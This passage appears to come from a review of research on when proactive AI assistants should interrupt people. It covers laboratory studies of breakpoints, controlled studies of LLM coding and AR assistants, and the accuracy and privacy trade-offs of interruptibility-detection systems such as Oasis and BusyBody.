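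Bailey and Konstan report that interruptions made people 3–27% slower, depending on the task. Counting words, for example, took 19.31 seconds with an interruption and 15.25 without. These figures compare interrupted and uninterrupted tasks within the group that got side tasks halfway through the main tasks. The most direct test of timing compares that group with the one that got side tasks at the boundary. The time spent on the main tasks did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.69), so this test did not show that waiting for the boundary saved time. Bailey and Konstan think differences in speed between people probably hid the effect.

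It did find that the group interrupted in the middle of tasks made about 0.22 errors per task, twice as many as the other group. But they made no more errors on the interrupted tasks than on the uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption hold back some of their attention to deal with it. If so, an assistant that might interrupt at any moment could cause mistakes even when it isn't interrupting, and a calculation that assigns a fixed amount of harm to each interruption would leave those mistakes out.

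People interrupted in the middle of tasks also reported more annoyance, at 11.40 on a scale from 1 to 25, compared with 7.29 for the others. The difference is 56% (the paper gives 64%), or about 0.86 standard deviations. Anxiety rose during the session in both groups, by 11.72 points on a 60-point range for people interrupted in the middle of tasks and by 6.28 points for the others. That difference is about 0.56 standard deviations and was only just statistically significant.

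However, the harder the main task was, the more annoying people found the side task, even when it came afterwards. One participant wanted a break before the side task. This adds to the doubts about bounded deferral's assumption that interrupting a free person is harmless, and it suggests that an assistant should sometimes pause after a breakpoint before speaking.

### Subtask boundaries

Monk and colleagues studied much smaller units of work. In three experiments with 20 people each, participants programmed a simulated video recorder by setting the start time, end time, day and channel. In the first experiment, the recorder disappeared for five seconds after every five seconds of programming. During each gap, half the participants followed a moving aeroplane with the mouse and the other half looked at a blank screen. The researchers then sorted the interruptions by whether the person had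 been starting a subtask such as setting the hour, working in the middle of one, or scrolling to the right number.

In the first experiment, people resumed significantly faster after an interruption at the start of a subtask than after one in the middle. *The Attentional Costs of Interrupting Task Performance at Various Stages* (Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton, 2002) had reported the same pattern. But the difference was not significant in the second experiment, where interruptions lasted three, five or seven seconds at random, or among the ten participants aged 55 to 69 in the third. Across the experiments, resumption times differed between moments of interruption by about 150–300 milliseconds for younger people and 200–475 for older ones. Monk and colleagues were interested in drivers, for whom 300 milliseconds can matter in an emergency, but such a delay would matter much less to someone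 writing a report.

Scrolling had a more consistent advantage. In both of the first two experiments, people resumed significantly faster after an interruption while scrolling than after other interruptions in the middle of a subtask. Scrolling is an easy moment to interrupt because the person is repeating one action until the right number appears and has little to remember. This fits the theory of memory for goals, but a system that only looks for boundaries between subtasks would miss such moments.

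What people did during the interruption affected how quickly they resumed more than its timing did. In the first experiment, people took 1.6 seconds to resume after following the aeroplane and 1.15 seconds after looking at a blank screen. With the blank screen, they could keep reminding themselves what they had been doing, which the theory predicts will help.

### The content and length of the interruption

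*What makes interruptions disruptive?* (Gillie and Broadbent, 1989) reports four experiments, each with ten people, that kept the moment of interruption the same and varied the interruption itself. Participants memorised a shopping list of five or seven items, then collected the items by moving around a town in a text-based computer game. The interruption came after the third or fourth item.

| Interruption | Length | Seconds per item without interruption | Seconds per item with interruption | Gillie and Broadbent's conclusion |
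|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | 30 seconds | 18.5 | 20.8 | Not disruptive |
| Simple sums | 2.75 minutes | 19.3 | 21.8 | Not disruptive |
| Memorising and recalling lists of words | 2.75 minutes | 18.4 | 21.7 | Disruptive |
| Sums with letters in place of digits | About 51 seconds | 22.0 | 22.6 | Disruptive |

The times cover the whole shopping trip, including the part before the interruption. With the coded sums, the overall slowdown was small, but people took 26.0 seconds per item after the interruption, compared with 22.4 in the same part of an uninterrupted trip. Gillie and Broadbent concluded that an interruption is disruptive if it resembles the main task or demands complex thinking, and that its length doesn't matter much.

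This conclusion is too strong for experiments with ten people each. The long series of simple sums slowed people by 2.6 seconds per item and the word lists by 3.4, a small difference to justify calling one harmless and the other disruptive. People also had to attend to the word lists immediately, so similarity wasn't the only thing that changed. And if the interruption caused the slowdown with word lists, we would expect it to be greater after the interruption than before, but the difference was not significant.

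Later experiments support the point about complexity but not the one about length. In Hodgetts and Jones (2006), people solving Tower of London puzzles, which also require planning a series of moves, took longer to recover their goal after longer and more complex interruptions. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found the same for interruptions of up to a minute. The activation formula predicts this effect of length for a goal that nobody is rehearsing. Each doubling of the goal's age lowers its activation by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, so activation falls as much between 5 and 10 seconds as between 30 and 60. An assistant's message should therefore be both well timed and quick to deal with.

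The finding on similarity is harder to apply to coding assistants. Their messages are usually about code, so they could interfere with the developer's memory of the code they were working on. But a message about the function on the screen might also remind the developer of what they were doing. Gillie and Broadbent's word lists resembled the shopping list but had nothing to do with it, so we can't tell from their experiment which effect would be stronger.

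### From news stories to useful help

Because the experimenters controlled when the interruptions came, their results are good evidence that timing can affect how quickly people resume, how many mistakes they make and how annoyed they are, at least over seconds or minutes. A more recent experiment, *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019), found similar effects. Undergraduates planned a weekend in Chicago and were interrupted at coarse breakpoints, at fine ones or not at all. They took longer to resume and reported more frustration and mental workload after interruptions at fine breakpoints, while interruptions at coarse ones had effects similar to no interruption. Whether they were interrupted once or three times per task made no difference. The fine breakpoints included the moment between finding a price and writing it down, so people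 often had to keep a number in mind, as they did at Iqbal and Bailey's worst moments.

The meta-analysis *Effects of interventions to reduce the negative consequences of interruptions* (2021) reviewed 33 laboratory experiments that tested 49 ways of making interruptions less harmful. Overall, the interventions improved accuracy on the main task by 1.03 standard deviations, a large effect. But this figure combines seven types of intervention, so it doesn't estimate the effect of better timing alone.

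It's less clear how far any of this applies to a proactive assistant. Most of the interruptions had nothing to do with the main task, so good timing could only reduce the harm they did. The pop-ups in Powers were closer to an assistant's messages because they were about the trip people were planning, but they weren't useful either. One offered people planning a weekend trip a discount on visits from Monday to Thursday. None of these experiments can show whether people would put up with bad timing if the message were useful.

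The windows also forced people to respond. Bailey and Konstan note that this resembles some system alerts but not subtler cues, which people can ignore until they are ready. A coding assistant that puts a mark in the margin lets the developer choose when to look at it, so better timing may help little. In the experiments that compared chosen moments, the researchers also knew the tasks in advance. Adamczyk and Bailey, Iqbal and Bailey, and Powers all had a person watch the screen and trigger the interruptions. Software would have to detect the same moments in unfamiliar work, and each mistake would reduce the benefit.

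Finally, most participants were students or other young adults doing short tasks with little to carry over from one to the next. A developer who has just committed a change may still have the design of a whole feature in mind, so even a coarse breakpoint might not free them to think about something else. Field studies have reported recovery times of many minutes, far longer than these experiments measured. Most of the laboratory sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to find out whether people would get used to an assistant's interruptions or switch it off.

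## Controlled studies of proactive assistants built on language models

In the older laboratory experiments, interruptions delayed and annoyed people without benefiting them. Since 2025, researchers have run controlled studies of assistants that offer help with the task itself. In the largest of these, students got more programming done with a proactive assistant, even when they used a version that fewer than half of them preferred to ordinary chat. However, none of the studies compared the same help given at different moments, so they are better evidence about whether unrequested help is worth having than about when to offer it.

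### Suggestions while programming

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, built an assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It worked in a chat panel next to the code and posted one-sentence summaries of things it could do, such as fixing a bug or adding a test. Students could open a summary to see the proposed code. Fixed triggers set the timing:

- **Typing or chatting:** The assistant stayed silent while the student was writing code, using the chat or looking at an earlier suggestion.
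- **Pausing:** It offered suggestions after five seconds without activity, but not within 20 seconds of the last suggestion or chat message. If the student started typing again before the suggestions were ready, it dropped them.
- **Errors:** If the student ran or submitted code that produced an error, it offered help immediately.

Chen and colleagues chose the five- and 20-second intervals after a pilot with four people. The rules depend on the assumption that a student who stops typing is planning or looking for ideas. But a student might also pause between looking something up and typing it, which was a bad moment to interrupt in Iqbal and Bailey's experiment. An error is probably a safer trigger, since the student has stopped editing and the suggestion addresses the problem they now face.

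Sixty-five students each worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order, on tasks such as extending an online shop's code. One version had a preview button that showed a suggestion as changes to the student's own code.

| Version | Minimum wait between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
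|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Standard with preview | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases are statistically significant. Each has a standard error of 5–6%, so the differences between the versions could easily be due to chance, and we can't conclude that more frequent suggestions made students less productive. But students called the frequent version distracting and annoying, and significantly fewer preferred it than preferred either of the others.

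Students opened more suggestions in the frequent version than in the standard one (9.5 versus 6.4 per task) but copied fewer of them (2.1 versus 3.1). These differences were not significant. If they are real, a company that counted only how often people opened suggestions would have concluded that the frequent version was doing better, even though it was less popular.

The frequent version also showed more suggestions at once and left out some guiding prompts, so the drop in preference may not be an effect of timing. Students may have disliked the shorter waits, the extra reading or the suggestions themselves.

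The gain over ordinary chat is also hard to attribute to proactivity. The ordinary assistant couldn't see the student's code, and one student called it "pretty useless" for that reason. The proactive versions could see the code. They also had a button for requesting suggestions, which students pressed an average of 1.7 times in the standard version and 2.9 times in the one with previews, so some of the help was requested. A cleaner test would give both assistants access to the code and the button, and let only one post suggestions unprompted.

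The results on test-writing are better evidence for unrequested help. Participants in every condition were told to write tests, but on the system-building tasks only 13.3% of solutions included them with ordinary chat, compared with 33.3% with a proactive assistant. Someone who has forgotten to write tests won't ask for help with them, so a reminder has to come unprompted. However, a single reminder just before submission might have worked equally well, with only one interruption.

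The study's instructions may have helped the proactive versions too. The researchers told students that the assistant would make suggestions "when you are stuck" and asked them to try using it if the suggestions seemed helpful. Students couldn't turn the suggestions off, and several asked for a way to do so or to change how often they appeared. The sessions were also too short to show how professionals would react over weeks of their own work, which a later field study at JetBrains examined.

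### Visibility and the cost of asking

A person may mind an interruption less if they can see it coming. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 students tried three versions of a programming assistant called Codellaborator, using each for one task of up to 30 minutes. The first version only answered prompts. The second also intervened on its own when activity in the editor set off one of six fixed triggers. The third offered the same kind of proactive help but also showed the assistant's presence and activity.

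The study concludes that the proactive versions were more efficient than the prompted one but disrupted people's work. The gains were in individual exchanges, such as the time people took to interpret a message, and the tasks took no less time overall. Students rated the visible version as less disruptive than the other proactive one, but the difference was not significant. The visible version also added chat threads attached to particular places in the code, so even a clear improvement could have come from finding messages next to the relevant lines rather than from seeing what the assistant was doing.

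The students thought aloud while they worked and had discussed each task with the assistant before starting. They therefore knew better what to expect than most people do when an assistant first interrupts them, so the study may understate the disruption in ordinary use.

The researchers also compared the triggers, using logs of 398 interventions. The comparison can suggest which triggers to keep, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a trigger influences both what the message is about and when it arrives. For example, a message sent after a program crashes will usually be about the crash, and people might welcome it just as much a minute later.

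A study of an assistant called ProMemAssist comes closer to testing timing. According to the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), the assistant uses a camera and speech transcripts to estimate what a person is keeping in mind during a task at a table. Before speaking, it weighs a message's importance and relevance against the risk of making the person forget something else. It then delivers the message, holds it for later or discards it. This design applies the psychology of interrupted goals. ProMemAssist delivered messages more selectively than an assistant that relied on a prompt alone. But because it also discards messages, people's reactions could reflect hearing fewer of them, or only the more important ones, as well as hearing them at better moments.

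An assistant that waits for a request can also be disruptive, because people must interrupt themselves to ask. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) tested an earpiece that whispers short prompts, 1.83 words long on average, to someone in a conversation. Participants rated a version that they had to ask for help at 4.73 out of 5 for disruption, partly because others could hear their questions. With the proactive version, they took 4.89 seconds on average to start answering a question, compared with 3.29 seconds with no assistant, so even a two-word prompt seems to take time to absorb. But response times alone make having no assistant look better than it was, because without help people answered only 37% of the prepared questions correctly.

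A developer who types a question into a chat panel doesn't disturb a conversation, so asking should burden them much less. They still have to leave the code and describe the problem, and a fair account of the burden of interruptions should count that effort against an assistant that waits to be asked.

### Step-by-step help with physical tasks

The boundaries between steps in physical tasks are often easy to see, so an assistant can try to speak at these breakpoints. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested augmented-reality glasses that display instructions while someone makes tea or a sandwich. The system uses the camera, head movements and a written guide to estimate which step the person is on and whether they have just started it, are in the middle, are about to finish or are moving on. It aims to explain each step at the beginning and introduce the next one near the end.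 It doesn't repeat a message if neither the step nor the person's progress through it has changed, and this rule reduced how intrusive the system seemed by more than half.

Twenty people used the glasses for a task that took about five and a half minutes on average. Eighteen found the system useful. Eight rated its timing excellent and eleven rated it acceptable. Three noticed mid-step interruptions, including one who was still scooping peanut butter when the glasses prompted the next step. They found these interruptions tolerable because the advice was correct but early. If the person scooping peanut butter had already put down the spoon, the same advice might have seemed well timed, whereas an unrelated message would have been a distraction at any point.

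Late advice was also a problem. One participant who had done the task before disliked waiting for instructions on a short, simple step. Once the glasses had begun guiding the work, the participant waited for instructions even when they knew what to do. Processing took 0.49 seconds on a powerful graphics card and 4.51 seconds on a small portable computer, and communication added about a third of a second. A delay of nearly five seconds may not matter while water is boiling, but it could take up most of a short step such as picking up a slice of bread.

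Xu and colleagues' measure of timing penalises lateness. For each period in which help would be useful, a message about the correct step scores

e^(−d)

where d is the fraction of the period that has passed. A message two seconds into a ten-second period scores e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and one at the very end scores 0.37. Messages outside the period or about the wrong step score zero. On three tasks that were not in its training data, the system correctly judged whether to help 75.3% of the time and averaged 0.672 on this measure. The formula always favours the earliest moment in the period, even if the person is pouring boiling water at that moment and would be safer reading the message two seconds later.

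Experience affected what people wanted from the glasses. Four participants found the messages somewhat long or excessive, and most of the four had done the task before. They generally agreed with the timing and content but wanted shorter reminders. By the decision theory described earlier, an assistant should need stronger evidence before interrupting experts, because they lose less when help doesn't come. The complaints suggest that it should also say less when it interrupts them. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in productivity gains between students with more and less Python experience, but only 9% of their students were beginners, so they could easily have missed a difference.

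Nobody in the glasses study did the task without help or with differently timed messages, so we can't tell how much the timing contributed to the favourable ratings. The same participants later rated the system above three rivals, but for that comparison they watched videos of the messages. Viewers can judge whether advice fits a step, but the advice doesn't interrupt anything they are doing.

### When an agent has finished

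When agents carry out longer tasks, another question is when to tell people the work is done. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about waits of up to several minutes. The waits were hard to predict, and one interviewee said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent work, which many felt was a waste of time, and one regularly missed the end of a task despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work, which sometimes absorbed them for longer than they intended.

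The researchers then built Sidecar, a side panel where people can discuss the task while the agent works. It lists decisions the agent has made without being told to and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people created short videos or prototype web applications, once with the panel and once without. The typical wait was a little over a minute. People spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They also reported that their attention drifted less with the panel.

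The study supports announcing that an agent has finished, because without an announcement, people who step away have to keep checking on it. Six participants described having to break off a side task to see whether the agent had stalled or needed them. But Pu and colleagues did not vary the timing of announcements or test going without them, so their results don't show whether an announcement should come immediately or wait for a breakpoint. They also tried using a language model to predict how long each wait would last, so that people could plan their return, but the estimates were too inaccurate for that and tended to be too long.

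Bounded deferral is a reasonable starting point. An agent that has stopped to ask a question makes no progress until it gets an answer, so it should usually interrupt sooner than an agent with a finished draft that nobody needs yet. The timing should also depend on what the person is doing. During the waits, participants answered a manager's questions, read email, texted and shopped, and an announcement would disrupt some of these activities more than others.

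Median mental demand was twice as high with Sidecar as without it (5 compared with 2.5 on a seven-point scale), even though participants were only waiting for the agent. They welcomed some of the extra thinking, but they also spent effort working out how suggestions related to the agent's work. One participant was still following up a suggestion when the panel produced another, and described a loop of thinking further and further ahead. An early design with cards that appeared and disappeared had drawn so much attention that the researchers replaced it with small text in a permanent panel, which was easier to ignore. Participants opened 45 of the 112 suggestions and explicitly dismissed only five.

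### What better models would change

Students in Chen and colleagues' experiment complained that some suggestions were irrelevant to their tasks. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so this should happen less often now. The glasses should also interrupt people mid-step less often as models get better at recognising what someone is doing, and faster processing would make late advice less common.

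Even a better model may not know what the person is trying to do. *CodingGenie* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turned Chen and colleagues' idea into an add-on for a widely used code editor and let people describe their task or choose which kinds of suggestion they wanted. In a small demonstration without users, the researchers requested three suggestions at the same place in the code for each of three projects. Four of the nine suggestions were relevant by default, compared with seven after the researchers added a task description and six after they selected the types of suggestion. The moment was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from the extra information. When an assistant seems to interrupt at bad moments, the problem may sometimes be missing information that the user could provide in a sentence.

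The productivity gains are harder to extrapolate, because assistants that wait for requests have also improved. Many coding agents can now read a project's files and carry out whole tasks on request, so a chat window that can't see the code is no longer a realistic comparison. Proactive help might add less than the 12–18% that Chen and colleagues measured, or it might add more by catching problems that nobody would think to ask about.

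Even if suggestions improve, people will still have to read and judge them. The experienced cooks who wanted shorter messages mostly agreed with what the messages said, and some of Sidecar's users felt overloaded by ideas they considered worth pursuing. A more capable model could make this worse, since it will find more things worth mentioning but people won't read any faster.

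## Systems that detect good moments from desktop activity

The experimenters who triggered interruptions by hand knew the task in advance. Ordinary software has no information about whether someone is writing a grant application or fixing a login page, but it can record that they saved a file, opened another and then switched to a music player. Human observers use similar cues to find breakpoints.

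Since the early 2000s, researchers have trained models on desktop activity, either to detect breakpoints or to predict whether a person would call themselves busy. The models usually beat simple guessing, but many published accuracy figures probably overstate how well the models would work for a new user. Still, a fairly inaccurate breakpoint detector made interruptions less frustrating in a live test with 16 students.

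### An email alert in Oasis

Iqbal and Bailey illustrate their system, Oasis, with someone who is drawing a diagram in Microsoft Visio when a collaborator emails a list of features to add to it. The alert goes through these steps:

1. The email program sends Oasis a request with a policy and a time limit, in this case "next fine breakpoint, within 300 seconds".
2. Oasis puts the request in a queue. Meanwhile it logs events such as key presses and shapes added to the diagram, and keeps the last 30 seconds of them.
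3. Every few seconds, statistical models use those events to classify the current moment as a coarse, medium or fine breakpoint, or as none.
4. The person inserts a shape and finishes setting its properties. The models classify this as a fine breakpoint, which matches the request.
5. Oasis signals the email program, which displays the alert.

If no matching breakpoint comes within five minutes, Oasis releases the alert anyway, as in bounded deferral. The alert then interrupts the person at an arbitrary moment, as it would have without Oasis, but five minutes later.

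Applications can choose among five policies:

| Policy | Example of a suitable message | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Next coarse breakpoint | A reminder about an upcoming talk | 190 seconds |
| Next medium breakpoint | An email about a related programming project | 158 seconds |
| Next fine breakpoint | A message about an error in the code the person is editing | 114 seconds |
| Next breakpoint of any type | A required meeting that starts in a few minutes | 225 seconds |
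| Coarsest breakpoint before the limit | Anything that can wait for the least disruptive moment | 659 seconds |

The last policy requires Oasis to predict whether a coarse breakpoint will arrive in the time left. Suppose a medium breakpoint arrives with 50 seconds left. Oasis checks its history for how often a coarse breakpoint followed a medium one within 50 seconds. If this happened 12 times out of 60, Oasis estimates a 20% chance. It waits if its threshold for waiting is below 20%, and otherwise releases the alert now.

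The suggested limits look unreliable. Iqbal and Bailey call them medians, but they match averages in an earlier paper, Iqbal and Bailey (2007), *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*. The limit for "any type" averages nine kinds of gap, some of them long, so it exceeds the limit for a fine breakpoint even though the next breakpoint of any type can't come later than the next fine one. The 190-second limit for coarse breakpoints could cause more trouble, because people in the 2007 data took an average of 434 seconds to get from a fine breakpoint to the next coarse one. The limit would often run out first, so the policy that should disturb people least could deliver many alerts at arbitrary moments.

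Oasis also leaves the choice of policy to the application. An email program would have to determine whether a message is urgent or relevant. A company that wants people's attention has an incentive to choose the fastest policy.

### How the models learned to recognise breakpoints

For the 2007 paper, six people each recorded at least an hour of their own work. Two edited documents, two edited images and two wrote programs. Twenty-four observers, eight for each kind of work, watched the recordings, marked the breakpoints they saw and explained their choices. They made 3,074 marks. Iqbal and Bailey divided the recordings into ten-second clips and accepted a breakpoint only where unusually many marks fell in the same clip, which left 445 breakpoints. A coarse breakpoint usually needed four marks, but a fine one usually needed only two, so the "correct answers" for fine breakpoints are based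 on weaker agreement.

The observers' explanations suggested which signals to use for each level:

- **Coarse:** The person switches to an unrelated program or comes back from one. Oasis can detect this in any application from the operating system's record of windows, mouse movements and key presses.
- **Medium:** The person opens another file or moves to a distant part of the same one. Oasis needs an add-on that reports events inside the application.
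- **Fine:** The person finishes a small operation such as a search or a formatting command. This also needs an add-on.

Iqbal and Bailey wrote Oasis add-ons for Visio, which reports about 500 kinds of event, and for the programming tool Visual Studio, which reports about 370. In any other application, Oasis can detect only coarse breakpoints until someone writes an add-on for it.

Observers did not mark the ends of sentences or lines of code as breakpoints, because people type, delete, select and scroll in such quick succession that few breaks are visible. Even a fine breakpoint in these data is therefore a bigger boundary than the pause at the end of a line, which an assistant triggered simply by inactivity might treat as a good moment to interrupt.

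### Finding breakpoints and telling them apart

The table compares the 2007 models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The last column shows how well they matched breakpoints marked by the people who did the work.

| Model | Accuracy on observers' labels | Baseline | Accuracy on the workers' own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse or none | 87.1% | 50% | 76.5% on average |
| Medium, fine or none, in documents | 69.4% | 39% | 56.0% and 72.7% |
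| Medium, fine or none, in images | 76.3% | 50% | 68.2% and 85.7% |
| Medium, fine or none, in programming | 75.8% | 51% | 14% and 50.0% |

In documents, 16 of the model's 26 errors confused medium breakpoints with fine ones, which can produce nearly the same events. Moving the cursor to the next paragraph is a fine breakpoint and moving it to another section is a medium one, but both may be logged as a scroll and a click. Similarly, opening a web browser may be a medium breakpoint if the person is looking up documentation and a coarse one if they are reading the news. A model can find a breakpoint by detecting a change in activity, but classifying it also requires information about how the old activity relates to the new one. Iqbal and Bailey suggest comparing the content before and after the breakpoint, which today's language models could do much better than the tools of 2007.

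Iqbal and Bailey's Oasis system detected breakpoints much less accurately with new users than in tests on its training data. Its models were trained on six people's programming and diagram editing. In tests on the same data, the programming models found 71% of coarse breakpoints, 84% of medium ones and 96% of fine ones. Six other people then ran Oasis during their own work and marked their breakpoints afterwards. Oasis and the users agreed on the location of only 43% of breakpoints in programming and 40% in diagram editing, and the models correctly identified between 2% and 42% of each type. In the thesis *A Framework For Intelligent Notification Management In Multitasking Domains*, Iqbal (2008) describes Oasis as telling the three levels apart "with reasonable accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

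A model that is accurate in a balanced test can also make many false detections when breakpoints are rare. The 2007 test of the coarse model used about equal numbers of coarse breakpoints and other moments, and the model wrongly classified 16% of the other moments as coarse. But in the full recordings, only about 70 of the 2,306 clips contained an accepted coarse breakpoint. At the same error rates, the model would make about 63 correct detections and 350 false ones, so roughly 85% of its detections would be wrong. The true share may be lower, because the test included many medium and fine breakpoints, which are easier to mistake for coarse ones than ordinary typing is. But people coded the events by watching the clips, and software might miss some of those events.

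### The live test

Iqbal and Bailey responded to the poor results by training a simpler model that detects breakpoints without classifying them by type. It detected 59% of breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram editing. They used it in a live test, first published in 2008, with 16 students who worked for about two hours each. Half designed a leisure space in Visio and half programmed image filters, and all could approach the task however they liked.

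Each student received 16 messages. Eight were relevant, such as links to useful example code, and eight were of general interest, such as news of software releases. Delivery requests came at random moments, and Oasis either delivered the message immediately or waited for the next breakpoint. When Oasis waited, students reported 20% less frustration and acknowledged messages 25% faster. The average delay was about 90 seconds.

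This test varied only the timing of the messages, unlike the controlled studies of AI assistants. Half of the messages were meant to help. Waiting also caused less frustration than delivering messages at random moments, whereas Adamczyk and Bailey's hand-picked moments had not significantly reduced frustration compared with random ones.

The faster reaction times matter less than the reduction in frustration, because a student who responds sooner after a message appears has still received it 90 seconds later than without the wait for a breakpoint. Iqbal and Bailey also measured how long students took to resume the main task, which better reflects how much an interruption disrupts work, but they list only frustration and reaction time among the main improvements. The test therefore supports waiting for breakpoints to reduce annoyance, but it gives little reason to expect people to get more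 done.

The students wanted messages relevant to their current task at medium or fine breakpoints, while they were still working on it. If such a message came later, they felt they had to go back. They preferred general messages at coarse breakpoints, after they had left the main task. By this reasoning, an assistant should report a bug in the current function soon after the developer finishes an edit, and hold a tip about another project until the developer switches tasks.

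The evidence for this rule is weaker than the evidence for waiting in general. It comes partly from interviews, and the students labelled the type of each breakpoint afterwards. Oasis did not assign relevant and general messages to particular breakpoint types, so other differences between those moments could have influenced the students. The rule is also hard to automate because it depends on the distinction the models made least reliably.

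### Predicting whether someone is available

Other researchers ignored the structure of the task and trained models to predict people's own judgements of whether they could be interrupted. Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues (2003), in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, recorded 602 hours of video and sound in the offices of four university administrators. At random moments, about twice an hour, a voice prompt asked them to rate their interruptibility from one to five. Research assistants then watched the five minutes before each prompt and noted things a sensor might detect, such as who was talking or whether the person was on the phone. This let the researchers find out which sensors were worth building before they built any.

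The model predicted whether the person would give the "least interruptible" rating. It was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting "interruptible". Talking was the best single predictor. A version that used only easily built sensors for speech, phone use, typing, mouse use and the time of day was right 76.5% of the time.

*Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) had office workers label recordings of themselves with three levels of interruption cost, the same method used for the filmed busy-period data. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) collected labels during the working day instead. Its program played a harp sound and showed a small window with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy", then trained a personal model on the answers.

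| Study | People tested | Signals | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson and colleagues | 4 | Speech, phone use, posture and objects handled, coded from video | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| Horvitz and Apacible | 2 | Computer activity, calendar, camera and microphone | 73% and 64% | 53% and 37% |
| Horvitz and colleagues (BusyBody) | 4 | Computer activity, calendar, speech, location and time | 70%, 71%, 85% and 87% | Not given |

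The percentages aren't directly comparable. If someone was busy 70% of the time, a program that always predicted "busy" would match BusyBody's 70% accuracy. BusyBody also recorded the person as busy if they ignored the window while using the computer or talking. Since the model predicted from computer activity and speech, part of its accuracy may come from learning this rule.

Horvitz and Apacible's test has a different weakness. They cut each recording into two-second slices and randomly set aside 15% of them for testing. One person's 9,384 slices contained only 202 changes between levels, so the average stretch at one level lasted about 90 seconds, or 46 slices. For almost every test slice, the model had therefore been trained on other slices from the same stretch, which made the test easier than predicting a new day would be.

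Models that rely on conversation work less well for people who concentrate alone. *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, 2005) reports that earlier models recognised 81.0% of the moments when managers did not want interruptions, but only 60.9% of them for researchers who programmed. Fogarty and colleagues therefore gave ten programmers 70 minutes to fix and extend a small painting program. About every three minutes, a sound and a flashing icon announced a mental arithmetic problem, which the programmers could open when they chose. The team measured interruptibility by how long the programmers waited before clicking.

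Programmers tended to finish an edit, or reach the line of code they were looking for, before responding to an interruption. Some waited more than a minute to finish adapting a block of code they had just pasted in. Of the 21 possible signals that the researchers labeled in the recordings, only editing predicted the delay. The interruptions introduced very few programming errors, which Fogarty and colleagues attribute to programmers being free to finish first. This supports designing coding assistants with notifications that people can ignore for a while, since the programmers found suitable stopping points without a system that modeled their attention.

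### From accuracy to benefit

A model can err by interrupting someone who is busy or by delaying a message for someone who is free. Hudson and colleagues report both kinds of error for their 672 prompts. The table totals each model's errors twice, first counting both kinds equally and then counting each interruption of a busy person three times. These weights are illustrative, since the study did not measure how harmful each kind of error was.

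| Rule | Accuracy | Busy people interrupted | Unnecessary delays | Cost with equal weights | Cost with 3:1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always interrupt | 68.0% | 215 | 0 | 215 | 645 |
| Most accurate model | 78.1% | 97 | 50 | 147 | 341 |
| More cautious model | 74.9% | 70 | 99 | 169 | 309 |

The less accurate model is the better choice if interrupting a busy person is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Hudson and colleagues describe this model as avoiding unwanted interruptions in 90% of its predictions, but that percentage includes all the moments when people were free. It would have interrupted people in 70 of the 215 moments when they were busy, or about a third.

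When a breakpoint detector misses a breakpoint, it mainly delays the alert. If Oasis finds 59% of breakpoints and its misses are independent, an alert will arrive on average at the 1.7th breakpoint (1/0.59) instead of the first. That delay may be acceptable for a software announcement, but a bug warning could arrive after the developer has committed the bug. A false detection delivers the alert in the middle of a task, so the alert is late and no less disruptive than if it had been sent immediately.

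#### Labelling and transfer

A personal model has to be trained on labels from the person who will use it. BusyBody collected between 470 and 2,365 labelled moments per person over several weeks. At five seconds each, answering would take between 40 minutes and more than three hours. Some labels came from windows that people ignored, so they spent less time answering than this, but a window that appears with a harp sound interrupts people even if they ignore it. Participants called the questions somewhat annoying.

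Using a model trained on someone else can be worse than using none. When Horvitz and Apacible applied each of two people's models to the other person, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, below the baselines of 37% and 53%. A model trained on recordings of these two people and a third scored 66% for the person with the 37% baseline, but only 55% for the person with the 53% baseline. Because the model had been trained on both people, these scores don't show that it would work for someone new.

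Response delays, like those Fogarty and colleagues measured, may be easier to collect as labels because nobody has to answer a question. An assistant could record how long people leave its suggestions unopened. These labels would be less certain, though, because people may also be slow to open a suggestion they didn't notice or had no use for.

#### Privacy

The sensing can be intrusive. BusyBody logged window titles, file names and web addresses, checked the calendar, detected speech and used wireless signals to work out where the person was. It could do this on the person's own computer or send the logs to a server. Hudson and colleagues put a camera and microphone in each administrator's office, and these also recorded visitors. The administrators could pause the recording or have any part of it destroyed before anyone watched it.

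Systems can achieve much of their accuracy without a camera. Horvitz and Apacible's models were 64% and 60% accurate with computer activity alone, and 73% and 64% accurate when they also used the calendar, camera and microphone. In Hudson and colleagues' study, a detector that senses only whether someone is speaking, without storing the words, could have provided much of the benefit.

An AI coding assistant already reads the files it works on, so it could look for medium and fine breakpoints in them with little extra monitoring. To find coarse breakpoints, it would also have to monitor the person's other programs, including those they use for private messages or breaks.

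## Benchmarks for deciding when an AI agent should speak

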